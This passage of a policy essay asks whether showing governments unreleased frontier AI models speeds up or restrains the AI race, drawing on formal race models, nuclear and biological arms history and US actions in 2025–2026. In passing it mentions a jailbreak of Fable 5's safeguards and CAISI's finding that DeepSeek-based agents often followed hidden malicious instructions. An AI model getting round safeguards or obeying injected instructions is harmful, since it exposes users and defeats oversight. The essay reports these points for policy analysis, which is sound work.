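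The administration's side also deserves some weight. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem and could have avoided the order by fixing it or pausing access. Officials may also have been worried about Mythos-class models in general, and the jailbreak may have prompted them to act. If so, the order was a crude response to a real concern. It cut off people using the models to repair software, while attackers could still use other models that found the same flaws.

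Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 which technical evaluations the decision was based on and who had taken part in them. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models and whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard. A government with enough technical staff could have answered the question about other models before acting, since Anthropic ran the comparison by the evening the order arrived.

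More information alone would not have fixed this. The government already had access to the models and a copy of the report, or at least a description of it. It seems to have lacked people who could tell the officials making the decision, within hours, how serious the finding was. CAISI does have such people, and Anthropic says they later judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government relied on the companies for much of the other expertise it needed. Anthropic's staff flew in to explain Fable 5, OpenAI's stayed to explain GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has since promised dedicated teams and computing power for government testing. This help is useful, but an official deciding whether to overrule a company would also want expertise that doesn't come from that company.

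The Defense Production Act offers a partial remedy. It allows agencies to hire experts outside the normal civil service rules and at higher pay, and to train a reserve of industry executives who can join the government in an emergency. No such reserve unit existed when the Institute for Law & AI published its memo.

### Powers that can also speed up AI

The same act could also speed up frontier AI, which is closer to what Congress wrote it for. During the pandemic, officials used Title I to get masks and ventilators made sooner. They could use it to make chip companies fill government orders first, and Title III lets the president subsidize production. On October 8, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million under Title III to expand oil refining. President Biden had already authorized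 Title III support for circuit boards and the packaging of advanced chips.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic unless the company dropped contract terms that barred the use of its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have had a plausible case for changing the terms on which it bought an existing model, but a much weaker one for making Anthropic retrain the model without its safeguards. He also points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behavior.

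A briefing about a powerful unreleased model could therefore lead a president to restrain the developer, demand the model for the armed forces, or help the company get more chips. Companies know this, so they have a reason to be careful about what they voluntarily tell the government.

Section 708, a little-used part of the act, could help with a slowdown. It lets companies make voluntary agreements that serve the national defense, with the president's approval, and protects them from antitrust suits for carrying out those agreements. The memo suggests that developers could use it to agree on a pause, or on a limit on how fast their training runs grow. They would have to persuade the president to approve the agreement, and under present arrangements the president would know each company's progress only from what the companies chose to disclose.

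## How knowledge of capabilities changes a race

A president briefed on unreleased AI capabilities might respond by helping the developer, as the Defense Production Act allows. In that case, telling governments what companies have built could bring money and political support to the technology that supporters of a slowdown want to hold back. People who want governments to see these capabilities usually assume that a government that understands frontier AI better will be more willing to restrain it.

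### Whether informing governments attracts investment

Even before ChatGPT, there was a worry that officials who grasped how powerful AI could become might conclude that their country had to build it first, and fund it accordingly. One writer leaned against talking to governments about advanced AI for this reason, but changed position after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off a race among companies. The writer reasoned that staying quiet could no longer prevent a race, and that officials who understood the danger might at least respond quickly to a warning sign.

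Others go further and argue that rivals already race about as hard as they can, so news of another breakthrough would hardly change their pace. They add that secrecy mainly keeps information from the public, because a determined rival will get it by spying. Soviet spies, for example, learned about the Manhattan Project while it was still hidden from Congress.

The point about spying is probably right, but it's doubtful that everyone is already at full speed. A government that took AI more seriously could still spend more on it or make data centers easier to build. Detailed disclosures could also show competitors which research directions work and help them persuade investors to fund them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a rival's effort depends partly on one's own, since a country that races may convince its rival to race too. If so, an American decision to speed up after a secret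 briefing could cause a Chinese effort that would not otherwise have happened.

Learning about the danger would not necessarily stop officials from racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that they might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival.

None of this shows how large the effect would be. Formal models can't show that either, but they help clarify when and why knowledge is dangerous.

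### A race in which states choose only how careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. Surprisingly, the danger in the model is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The paper calls this "the curse of too much information".

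Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, studied a race between two states and dropped the earlier model's assumption that the team with the best performance always wins. Each state has a random capability *x*, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely, and then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows the state down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. The winner uses the technology, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.

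A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η, or enmity, is how much the state loses when its rival wins instead. At η = 0.9, a rival's safe win is worth 0.1, barely better than a disaster.

The last ingredient is decisiveness, *m*, which measures how surely a small lead in performance turns into victory. A state whose performance is ahead by *L* wins with probability

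1 / (1 + *e*^(−*mL*))

If *m* is 0, both sides are equally likely to win. If *m* is 6, the better performer wins 65% of the time with a lead of 0.1 and 95% of the time with a lead of 0.5. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, which is the case Armstrong and colleagues studied.

The range of capabilities, μ, also matters. A state that abandons every precaution gains one unit of performance, and the average gap in capability between the two states is μ/3. At μ = 1 the average gap is 0.33, so cutting corners can easily change the winner. At μ = 4 the average gap is 1.33, and cutting corners often can't close it.

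Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: neither state knows any capabilities, each knows only its own, or both know both.

### The fully decisive case

The effects are easiest to see when the better performer always wins. Suppose η = 0.9 and both states know that the leader is ahead by 0.09. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it. If the leader sets its safety at 0.1, the laggard can draw level only by cutting its own safety to 0.01, which would give it a 1% chance of a victory worth 1. Staying behind gives the laggard a 10% chance of an outcome worth 0.1, which is equally good. If the leader took any more care, the laggard would do better by overtaking, so the leader sets its safety at 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90%.

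The leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity (η), up to a maximum of 1. When η is 0.9, a gap of 0.45 allows a safety level of 0.5 and reduces the risk to 50%. Lower enmity also reduces the risk, because the laggard has less to gain by overtaking. If η were 0.5, the same gap would allow a safety level of 0.9 and leave a risk of 10%.

If each state knows only its own capability, a more capable state expects to win more often, so it can take more care. Its safety level is *x*/(1 + η), again capped at 1. A leader with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of about 0.26, which means a 74% risk of disaster. Learning the rival's capability could raise or lower this risk. The risk rises to 90% if the leader learns that its rival is at 0.41, a gap of 0.09, and falls to 50% if it learns that the rival is at 0.05, a gap of 0.45.

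When neither state knows even its own capability, both choose the same safety level *s* and each wins half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount *d* raises a state's chance of winning by *d*/μ, and winning is worth η*s* more than losing. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the half of cases where the state would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *d*/2. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(2η).

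Averaging over every possible pair of capabilities gives the following risks of disaster at η = 0.9.

| What each state knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Average risk at μ = 1 | Average risk at μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ/(2η) | 44% | 0% |
| Its own capability | *x*/(1 + η) | 65% | 7.5% |
| Both capabilities | gap/η | 63% | 21% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Knowing both capabilities, rather than only their own, makes little difference at μ = 1 but nearly triples the risk at μ = 4. At this level of enmity, the extra knowledge increases the risk once μ passes about 1.44.

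This is because what states know changes which situations are dangerous. When states know only their own capability, a strong state takes full precautions, so a disaster can happen only if both are weak. At μ = 4, that means both are below 1.9, which happens 23% of the time. When states know both capabilities, a disaster can happen whenever they are close in capability, even if both are strong. They are within 0.9 of each other 40% of the time.

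### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

Real technology races also depend on luck, which makes knowledge of a rival's capabilities less dangerous. If a small lead only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, the state gains little by taking fewer precautions, even when it knows its rival is close. As *m* approaches 0, both states take full precautions whatever they know.

Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9. The race was riskier when states knew only their own capability if decisiveness was below about 6, and riskier when they also knew their rival's if it was above 6. The researchers concluded in a plain-language summary that revealing capabilities is better than keeping them private unless the race is highly decisive. They also warned against drawing strong conclusions from any one model, including their own.

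The paper illustrates the model with real races, including the supposed missile gap of the 1950s, the launch of Sputnik and South Africa's secret nuclear program, but we can't infer the value of *m* for AI from any of them. If AI automates AI research, a small lead could grow quickly and the race would be highly decisive. If Chinese companies can keep learning from American models and methods, a small American lead may decide very little.

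Seeing an unreleased model could also change how decisive officials believe the race is. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that expect fast and certain progress probably think the race is highly decisive. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. Once the estimates narrowed, the United States drastically increased its spending and became more willing to take risks. A convincing demonstration that an internal model can do AI research might have a similar effect. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of a race, risk always rises with decisiveness when each state knows only its own capability, unless the risk is zero.

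Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster that harms both sides. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because its own precautions protect it less. Risk was higher in every version they solved or simulated. This assumption probably fits AI better than the basic model does, since a company in second place can also lose control of an AI system it uses internally.

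### Whether a close race is the dangerous one

The argument against sharing capabilities depends on close races being dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, complicates this with a different model, in which states may deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. In the model, when rivals are highly hostile, a fairly capable laggard gambles on a risky technology to gain an advantage. The shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, so the remaining gap is part of the danger in this case.

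In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paid volunteers, many of them from South Africa and Poland, played a simplified race in which they could choose unsafe development. Falling behind made players more likely to choose it. This is some evidence against the hope that a state will compete less once it knows it is well behind. However, governments may behave differently from paid volunteers, and a government that falls behind can also try to negotiate.

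An accurate estimate of the American lead over China could therefore be either reassuring or dangerous. One Chinese official might think a seven-month lead is impossible to close, while another might think it is easy. The models express gaps in abstract units, so they can't be used to determine which official would be right.

### A government that learns only about its own companies

No situation in the table exactly matches an American government that learns what American companies have built but still knows little about Chinese companies. The closest comparison is probably the step from knowing nobody's capability to knowing one's own. In the model, this step never lowers the risk at any level of decisiveness. With the numbers above, it raises the risk from 44% to 65% at μ = 1, and from 0% to 7.5% at μ = 4.

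At μ = 1, even the strongest possible state becomes less careful, choosing a safety level of 0.53 instead of 0.56. So knowledge can also be dangerous for a government that discovers its companies are strong.

This is the best formal support for the view that visibility could backfire, but the model fits the American case only loosely. In the model, both states learn their own capability at the same moment, while the debate in Washington is about what American officials know. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not solve a case in which only one side learns. More importantly, the state in the model chooses how much safety to have, whereas in the United States the companies mostly choose, and they already know what their AI systems can do. If the companies are the ones racing, informing officials would change the race only through what officials then did, such as funding a company or ordering it to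 be more careful.

Whole-lab inspection, or an exchange of test results between Washington and Beijing, would resemble the step from knowing only one's own capability to knowing both sides' capabilities. In the model, sharing knowledge with a rival is better than keeping it within one government, provided that luck still plays a large part in who wins.

### What these models leave out

In both models, nobody can pause or sign a treaty. The race always ends with one side using the technology, and each side chooses only how careful to be before then.

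In the model, both sides also know from the start exactly how dangerous the technology is. A safety level of 0.3 means a 70% risk of disaster. No briefing could therefore reveal that the danger is greater than officials thought. But the hope that visibility will lead to restraint depends on such a discovery. In the earlier payoff table, it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which both countries prefer restraint.

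Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with trust and make agreements harder to reach. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest future work on races in which agreements are possible, because information might then let states make their restraint depend on each other's behavior. They also leave out voluntary disclosure and spying.

The same gap weakens the case against visibility. Emery-Xu and colleagues hold each state's budget fixed and assume that both have already entered the race, so their model doesn't address the worry that a briefing will persuade a government to spend more or to start racing. The model supports the narrower claim that knowing capabilities can change how many precautions a state takes.

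### Races in which developers can slow down

More recent models include restraint as a choice, and most of them give more favorable results for transparency. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can each choose any speed from a complete pause to a full race. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm's top speed. If the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

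They then suppose that a firm's new models stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them. A firm that has promised to keep pace with safety could secretly speed up, and by the time its rival noticed, the firm would have a lasting lead. When the danger is low, firms will not pace themselves, no matter how quickly they would be caught. When it is high enough, pacing can survive any delay in detection, because getting ahead of safety is not worth the risk even for a firm nobody is watching. At levels of danger in between, pacing survives only if the delay is short.

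A simple calculation uses the profit and discount rates from one of the paper's examples but keeps the disaster rate constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety. Pacing then fails at any disaster rate below 0.5 and can withstand any delay in catching a cheat once the rate reaches 1. In the middle range between those rates, firms have more time to catch a cheat as the disaster rate rises. The longest delay pacing can withstand is about 0.2 in the model's units of time at a rate of 0.7, and about 0.6 at a rate of 0.9.

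Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded assessor such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, could shorten the delay by tracking internal research. This is a direct argument for visibility into unreleased models, but the rival firm would have to learn what the assessor finds. A confidential report to the government would help only if officials warned the rival or punished the cheating firm themselves.

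Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is less encouraging. It studies firms that can stop developing AI but can't restart, and that learn only after a delay that their rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would fall too far behind before its rival noticed and stopped too.

When firms only partly trust each other, slightly faster monitoring could destroy a fragile agreement to stop racing that much faster monitoring would have protected. In one of the paper's numerical examples, each firm thinks its rival has only about an 8% chance of being rational, and expects an irrational rival never to stop. Two rational firms can still stop together if it takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to detect that a rival has stopped. With somewhat faster detection, each would rather keep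 racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first and counting on the other to follow becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56.

### Seeing a rival's progress and sharing it

Knowing that a company has made a discovery is also different from being able to use it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. It starts from the AI Futures Project's figures for development at full speed, in which the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. In the model, a rule binding all three companies and chosen to maximize their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

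Gan finds that the companies would slow to this pace without any rule if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. No company could then get ahead by hurrying, and each would bear the full added risk of its own research. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private. Anything they did publish would also reach foreign rivals.

Monitoring has no such effect, because it doesn't make any discovery public. Gan applies this to the White House accord and concludes that its audits could make companies safer but would not slow them down, since each company would gain as much as before by speeding up. By the same logic, even if officials knew everything about unreleased models, the race would continue at the same speed until they used that knowledge to impose a limit.

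### Whether learning of the danger brings restraint

Even a government that learned the full extent of the danger might not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race in which a higher risk of catastrophe does not deter the players. In the earlier payoff table, a country that is sure its rival will race faces a similar trap.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that self-interest could lead countries to prefer a moratorium. It uses the same kind of contest as Emery-Xu and colleagues, but lets each country choose a moratorium. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, too, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain. Over the middle range of danger, however, the same two firms may either pace themselves or race, depending on what each expects the other to do. Evidence about the danger would not show either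 firm what the other will do, but a firm that could quickly see its rival slow down would have less reason to expect it to race.

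## What earlier governments did when they learned of a new weapon

Formal models don't settle whether knowledge makes a race safer or more dangerous, because that depends on quantities nobody can measure for AI. History can help a little. Governments have learned of powerful new weapons before, and many of their once-secret papers are now public, so researchers can compare what those governments knew with what they did.

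### The atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinting that German physicists were already working on it. He asked for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action" (Einstein 1939, *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR*). Roosevelt replied on October 19 that he had set up a board to investigate (Roosevelt 1939, *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*).

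Einstein's letter, often cited as the warning that started an arms program, achieved little at first. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the committee Roosevelt formed in response gave the physicists $6,000, and the full industrial effort began only two years later, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Meanwhile, a British committee had concluded that a uranium bomb was practicable, and the Nuclear Museum credits its report with giving American officials more confidence in the project. By 1944 the Manhattan Project was costing 0.4% of US GDP, Emery-Xu and colleagues note. Good evidence that the weapon would work helped persuade the government to build factories, which Einstein's general warning had not done. A test of an unreleased AI model would probably resemble the British report more than Einstein's letter.

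Roosevelt approved the early research because he didn't want Hitler to be the only leader with atomic bombs, according to the US Energy Department's OSTI. Einstein later called signing the letter to Roosevelt the "one great mistake in my life", according to Letters of Note (2009). He told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. On this view, he made the mistake because he knew too little about Germany's work.

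The Manhattan Project continued after the Americans learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. US investigators following the Allied armies found papers showing this in Strasbourg in November 1944. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, soon left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the government had spent most of the money, and the United States was still at war with Japan. If the Americans had known in 1941 what they learned in Strasbourg, they might not have started the project.

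### The hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test. In response, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, reviewed all its work, according to a memorandum in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb.

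The US government had well-informed advice about the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, included several people who had worked on the first atomic bombs. The committee thought a concentrated effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and that it might be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. None of the eight members present supported an all-out effort to build it, but they recommended more work on tactical atomic weapons and on producing nuclear material.

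Six of the eight advisers wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They believed the pledge could work without inspectors because no country could be confident in its design without a test, which existing instruments would very probably detect. If another country broke the pledge, the United States could still retaliate with atomic bombs. An agreement would therefore have required very little knowledge of what Soviet laboratories were doing.

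On January 31, 1950, President Truman overruled the advisers' unanimous opposition and went ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Herbert York later examined their opposition in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. By the usual account, Truman asked whether the Soviets could build the weapon, was told they could, and saw no alternative.

The advisers knew far more about the American weapon than about Soviet work. They were far from certain that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, but it tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and a full one in 1955. Truman's fear proved better founded than their forecast. That doesn't show that the Soviet Union would have rejected a pledge, since the United States never proposed one.

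### Sputnik and the missile gap

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the new pressure on the United States to race came largely from voters and Congress, who had just learned what the Soviets could do. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the launch led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite program he had treated as a low priority, but he had already expected a Soviet satellite. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, quote an aide who recalled him saying he had worried about one for at least three years. American Heritage reports that he also knew the United States was ahead in missiles, which the public didn't know.

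Intelligence agencies were alarmed too. In December 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By early 1960 they had reduced this to between 140 and 200 launchers by mid-1961. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) blames the overestimates on tight Soviet security and American inexperience with missiles. Analysts had found no firm evidence that the Soviets were deploying ICBMs, but decided that this didn't mean there were none. They would have preferred not to give numbers, but military planners needed them.

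John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* says spy-plane photographs had already disproved it, and that Eisenhower's administration couldn't reveal this without exposing its spying. But the photographs can't have settled the matter inside the government, because the CIA's account says the agencies discovered their error only in mid-1961.

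That September, a secret *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even this was too high. A 1963 estimate, also published by that office, found that the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM at only four launchers. The United States had 42 ICBMs in mid-1961, plus 80 missiles on submarines.

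The United States kept building ICBMs. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, written that September, Robert McNamara called the Soviet build-up "deliberately paced, not a crash program", but he still planned for 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a new and cheaper type of ICBM, by mid-1967. The New Republic counted 800 Minutemen and 54 larger Titan missiles in the middle of the decade. McNamara (1967), in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, put the number of Minuteman launchers at 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the country had produced over 1,000 ICBMs by 1965, which is a little early.

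In a later interview, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara explained his decision by saying that a missile took five to seven years to go from order to deployment, so he had to prepare for the "most probable worst case" instead of the force the Soviets had in 1961. He recalled that Carl Kaysen, of the National Security Council staff, thought about 400 missiles would be enough, and conceded that Kaysen might have been right. But in his own 1961 memorandum, McNamara had expected new Minutemen to take only about 26 months once production capacity had expanded, and had written that the United States would notice a larger Soviet build-up in time to respond. If that was correct, he could have ordered fewer missiles and waited.

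Domestic politics gave him a reason not to. He told WGBH that Congress was constantly pressing him to buy more. By December 1963, government calculations suggested that the United States could destroy half of Soviet industry and kill 115 million people without using any Minuteman missiles, if its other weapons worked as expected. The budget director, Gordon (1963), used these figures in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* to argue for a slower build-up. He recognized that Congress and the public might be reluctant to accept the first military budget without a further increase in strategic weapons.

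Better intelligence did make some difference, because accurate estimates made it easier to refuse the armed forces the missiles they wanted. They had wanted 2,600 Minuteman missiles by 1967, and McNamara recalled a general telling Kennedy about plans for 10,000. The September 1961 estimate was that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, while the Air Force had predicted 250. The actual number that October was about 105 to 120.

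### Treaties that satellites and inspectors could check

The main change by 1961 was satellite photography. CORONA, the first successful American spy satellite program, began taking photographs in August 1960. According to the National Security Archive, photographic satellites could locate Soviet launch complexes and show the number and type of their launchers. President Johnson said in 1967 that the satellites "let me know how many missiles the enemy has," according to a document from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites.

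Even so, the two countries took almost 12 years to limit their missiles. In June 1967 McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defenses were destabilizing because they would push each side to build more weapons. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused, and notes that neither country wanted to be inferior. By 1972 the Soviet Union had as many missiles as the United States, and both governments knew they couldn't win a nuclear war. In May they signed agreements that limited missile defenses and temporarily froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what those satellites were meant to observe.

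The freeze covered launchers because satellites could count them. It didn't limit the warheads inside each missile, which satellites couldn't reliably count. Both countries then fitted several warheads to many of their missiles, so the number of warheads kept growing while launchers stayed within the limit.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors on the ground as well, partly because many missiles were on mobile launchers that were hard to track from space. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors visited bases, watched soldiers destroy missiles, and monitored the gates of one factory in each country.

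### A weapons ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, less than seven weeks before the missile agreements, and the United States and the Soviet Union both joined it. It banned a class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The United States had given up its own program in 1969 without knowing much about the Soviet one. President Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons added little to the military strength of a country with nuclear weapons.

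The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It created a supposedly civilian organization, Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some of the work took place in closed cities, which most maps left out and ordinary citizens couldn't visit. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it. Western governments began to understand the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program in 1992.

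Lack of knowledge may have encouraged the Soviets too. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists said they put performance ahead of safety partly because they feared the United States might catch up. Inspecting American laboratories might have reassured the Soviets that there was no race, but the inspectors would also have learned a good deal about American biology.

The missile and germ weapons agreements are useful to compare because the same governments signed them in the same spring. The Soviet Union also broke the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found it in 1983, while still under construction, and the Soviets eventually admitted the violation and tore the radar down. The biological program, a much more serious breach, ran for almost two decades. The cases differed in other ways, including how useful each government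 thought the weapons were, but they are good evidence that agreements last better when members can see violations.

In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a South African nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and pressure from Washington, Moscow and other governments led South Africa to abandon the test. Its nuclear program is nevertheless sometimes used as an argument for secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that South Africa assembled its first bomb in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race, because other countries didn't know how far it had got. But South Africa's neighbors had little capacity to build bombs of their own, and secrecy also protected the program from the kind of pressure that had stopped the 1977 test.

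### What the cases have in common

Knowledge of a new weapon preceded both acceleration and restraint. The American side of each case looks like this:

| Case | What the US government knew | What it didn't know | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1941 | A bomb was probably practicable | How far Germany had got | Built it |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | The weapon would probably work | How far the Soviet Union had got | Built it |
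| ICBMs, September 1961 | The Soviet Union had very few | How many it would build later | Bought far more, but fewer than its generals wanted |
| Missile agreements, 1972 | How many launchers each side had | How many warheads the Soviets would add | Accepted limits |
| Biological weapons, 1969–1972 | Its own weapons added little to its nuclear forces | The size of the Soviet program | Gave them up and signed a ban |

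Fear of a rival's unseen weapons work explains the decisions to build the atomic and hydrogen bombs fairly well. It doesn't explain the missile build-up as easily, since officials had just learned that the rival was behind. It also didn't stop the United States from giving up biological weapons while knowing little about the Soviet program.

A better explanation is what leaders expected to gain from the weapon. Roosevelt and Truman thought it could be disastrous if an enemy had the new bomb and the United States did not. By 1972 another hundred missiles would have made little difference to either superpower, and Nixon's advisers saw little use for germ weapons. The ICBM program of the 1960s is a partial exception, because buying extra missiles had political value at home even though analysts could show that they added little military value.

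Truman had an unusually clear warning from people who understood the weapon, and he built it anyway. This is evidence against the sufficiency reading, that governments will restrain a danger they see coming. The strict reading also fits the history poorly, because the United States renounced biological weapons while knowing little about its rival's program. But the Soviet violations show that a ban is weak when nobody can check compliance. Visibility seems to have mattered more for making sure that other governments held back than for deciding to hold back.

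Five cases can't prove this. They are famous partly because something dramatic happened, and a government that considered a possible weapon and quietly dropped it would leave less of a record. The effect of timing is also hard to separate from the effects of other factors. The agreements that lasted came after both sides had large arsenals, so they show how countries stopped adding to those arsenals rather than how they avoided building a weapon at all.

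### How AI differs

The hydrogen bomb needed a test that other countries could detect from far away. A model used only inside one company produces no comparable signal, even if satellites can find the data center it runs in. AI research is more like biology in this respect, because the most important evidence in both is indoors.

The limit on launchers also suggests that a limit on chips would give developers a stronger reason to look for better algorithms, much as the freeze on launchers gave the superpowers a reason to add warheads. A count would also go out of date faster than it did for missiles, because a model's power may change over time, while a missile's stays roughly the same after it is installed.

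Governments also have less time to correct mistakes about AI. American intelligence took nearly four years to discover that its first estimates of Soviet missiles after Sputnik were far off, and satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites for more than a decade before the first limits on launchers. The American lead in AI is measured in months, so an error that lasted as long as the belief in a missile gap could outlast the period in which a slowdown would be useful.

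Perhaps the largest difference is that private companies are already building frontier AI with their own money and have commercial reasons to continue. In 1939 an American bomb needed government money, so telling the president could start a program and keeping quiet might have prevented one. Truman could have stopped work on the hydrogen bomb by refusing to approve it. Telling officials about an unreleased AI model can't start a race that is already under way, though it could add public money and military demand. A president who wanted restraint would have to do more than refuse to approve a government program, because the companies could carry on without it.

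## What the US government did with what it saw, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration repeatedly learned about powerful AI models before the public could use them. Its record tests what officials do with such knowledge more directly than the history of missiles or bombs does. Critics of the argument for visibility expect officials to use that knowledge to compete with China, buy better tools and choose who else gets them. The critics were right for most of the two years. The main exception came in the autumn of 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly got three companies to stop a line of research after their unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used encryption.

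| What officials learned | From whom | What they did | Stated purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025: DeepSeek's models were weaker and less secure than American ones | CAISI's own tests | Published the results | Warn Americans about foreign AI | Helped American companies compete; slowed nothing |
| February 2026: Anthropic would not drop two limits on military use | Anthropic, as a supplier | Threatened the company, then told agencies to stop using its products | Freedom to use AI for any lawful purpose | Served purchasing |
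| June 2026: users could get around Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon | Barred foreign nationals from two models | Keep the models from foreign military intelligence | Interrupted a release |
| June 2026: GPT-5.6 was about as good at hacking as Mythos | OpenAI | Asked for a staged release and approved customers | Cybersecurity | Delayed release; allocated access |
| July 2026: more models with strong hacking skills were coming | Developers | Took over decisions on early access | Find and fix software flaws | Allocated access |
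| September 2026: developers were also showing new models to Britain's AISI | Unclear | Asked that American agencies test first | Unclear | Allocated access |
| Autumn 2026: unreleased models had found weaknesses in encryption | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Asked them to pause the research | Protect encryption and national security | Reportedly slowed one line of research |

### Comparing American and Chinese models

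In *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House told CAISI to test American frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. CAISI was also to assess how capable rival countries' models were, how widely people were adopting them and whether they might contain backdoors, and to publish evaluations of whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points. The plan included no instruction for CAISI to consider when development should slow down.

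CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, followed on September 30, 2025. AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working with. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

This openly contributed to competition, since it would most likely steer customers toward American products. But anyone could download DeepSeek's models, so we can learn little from the episode about how officials react to unreleased ones. The same measurements could also help a negotiator, who would need to know how far apart the two countries' models were before proposing a common limit.

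### The Pentagon and Anthropic

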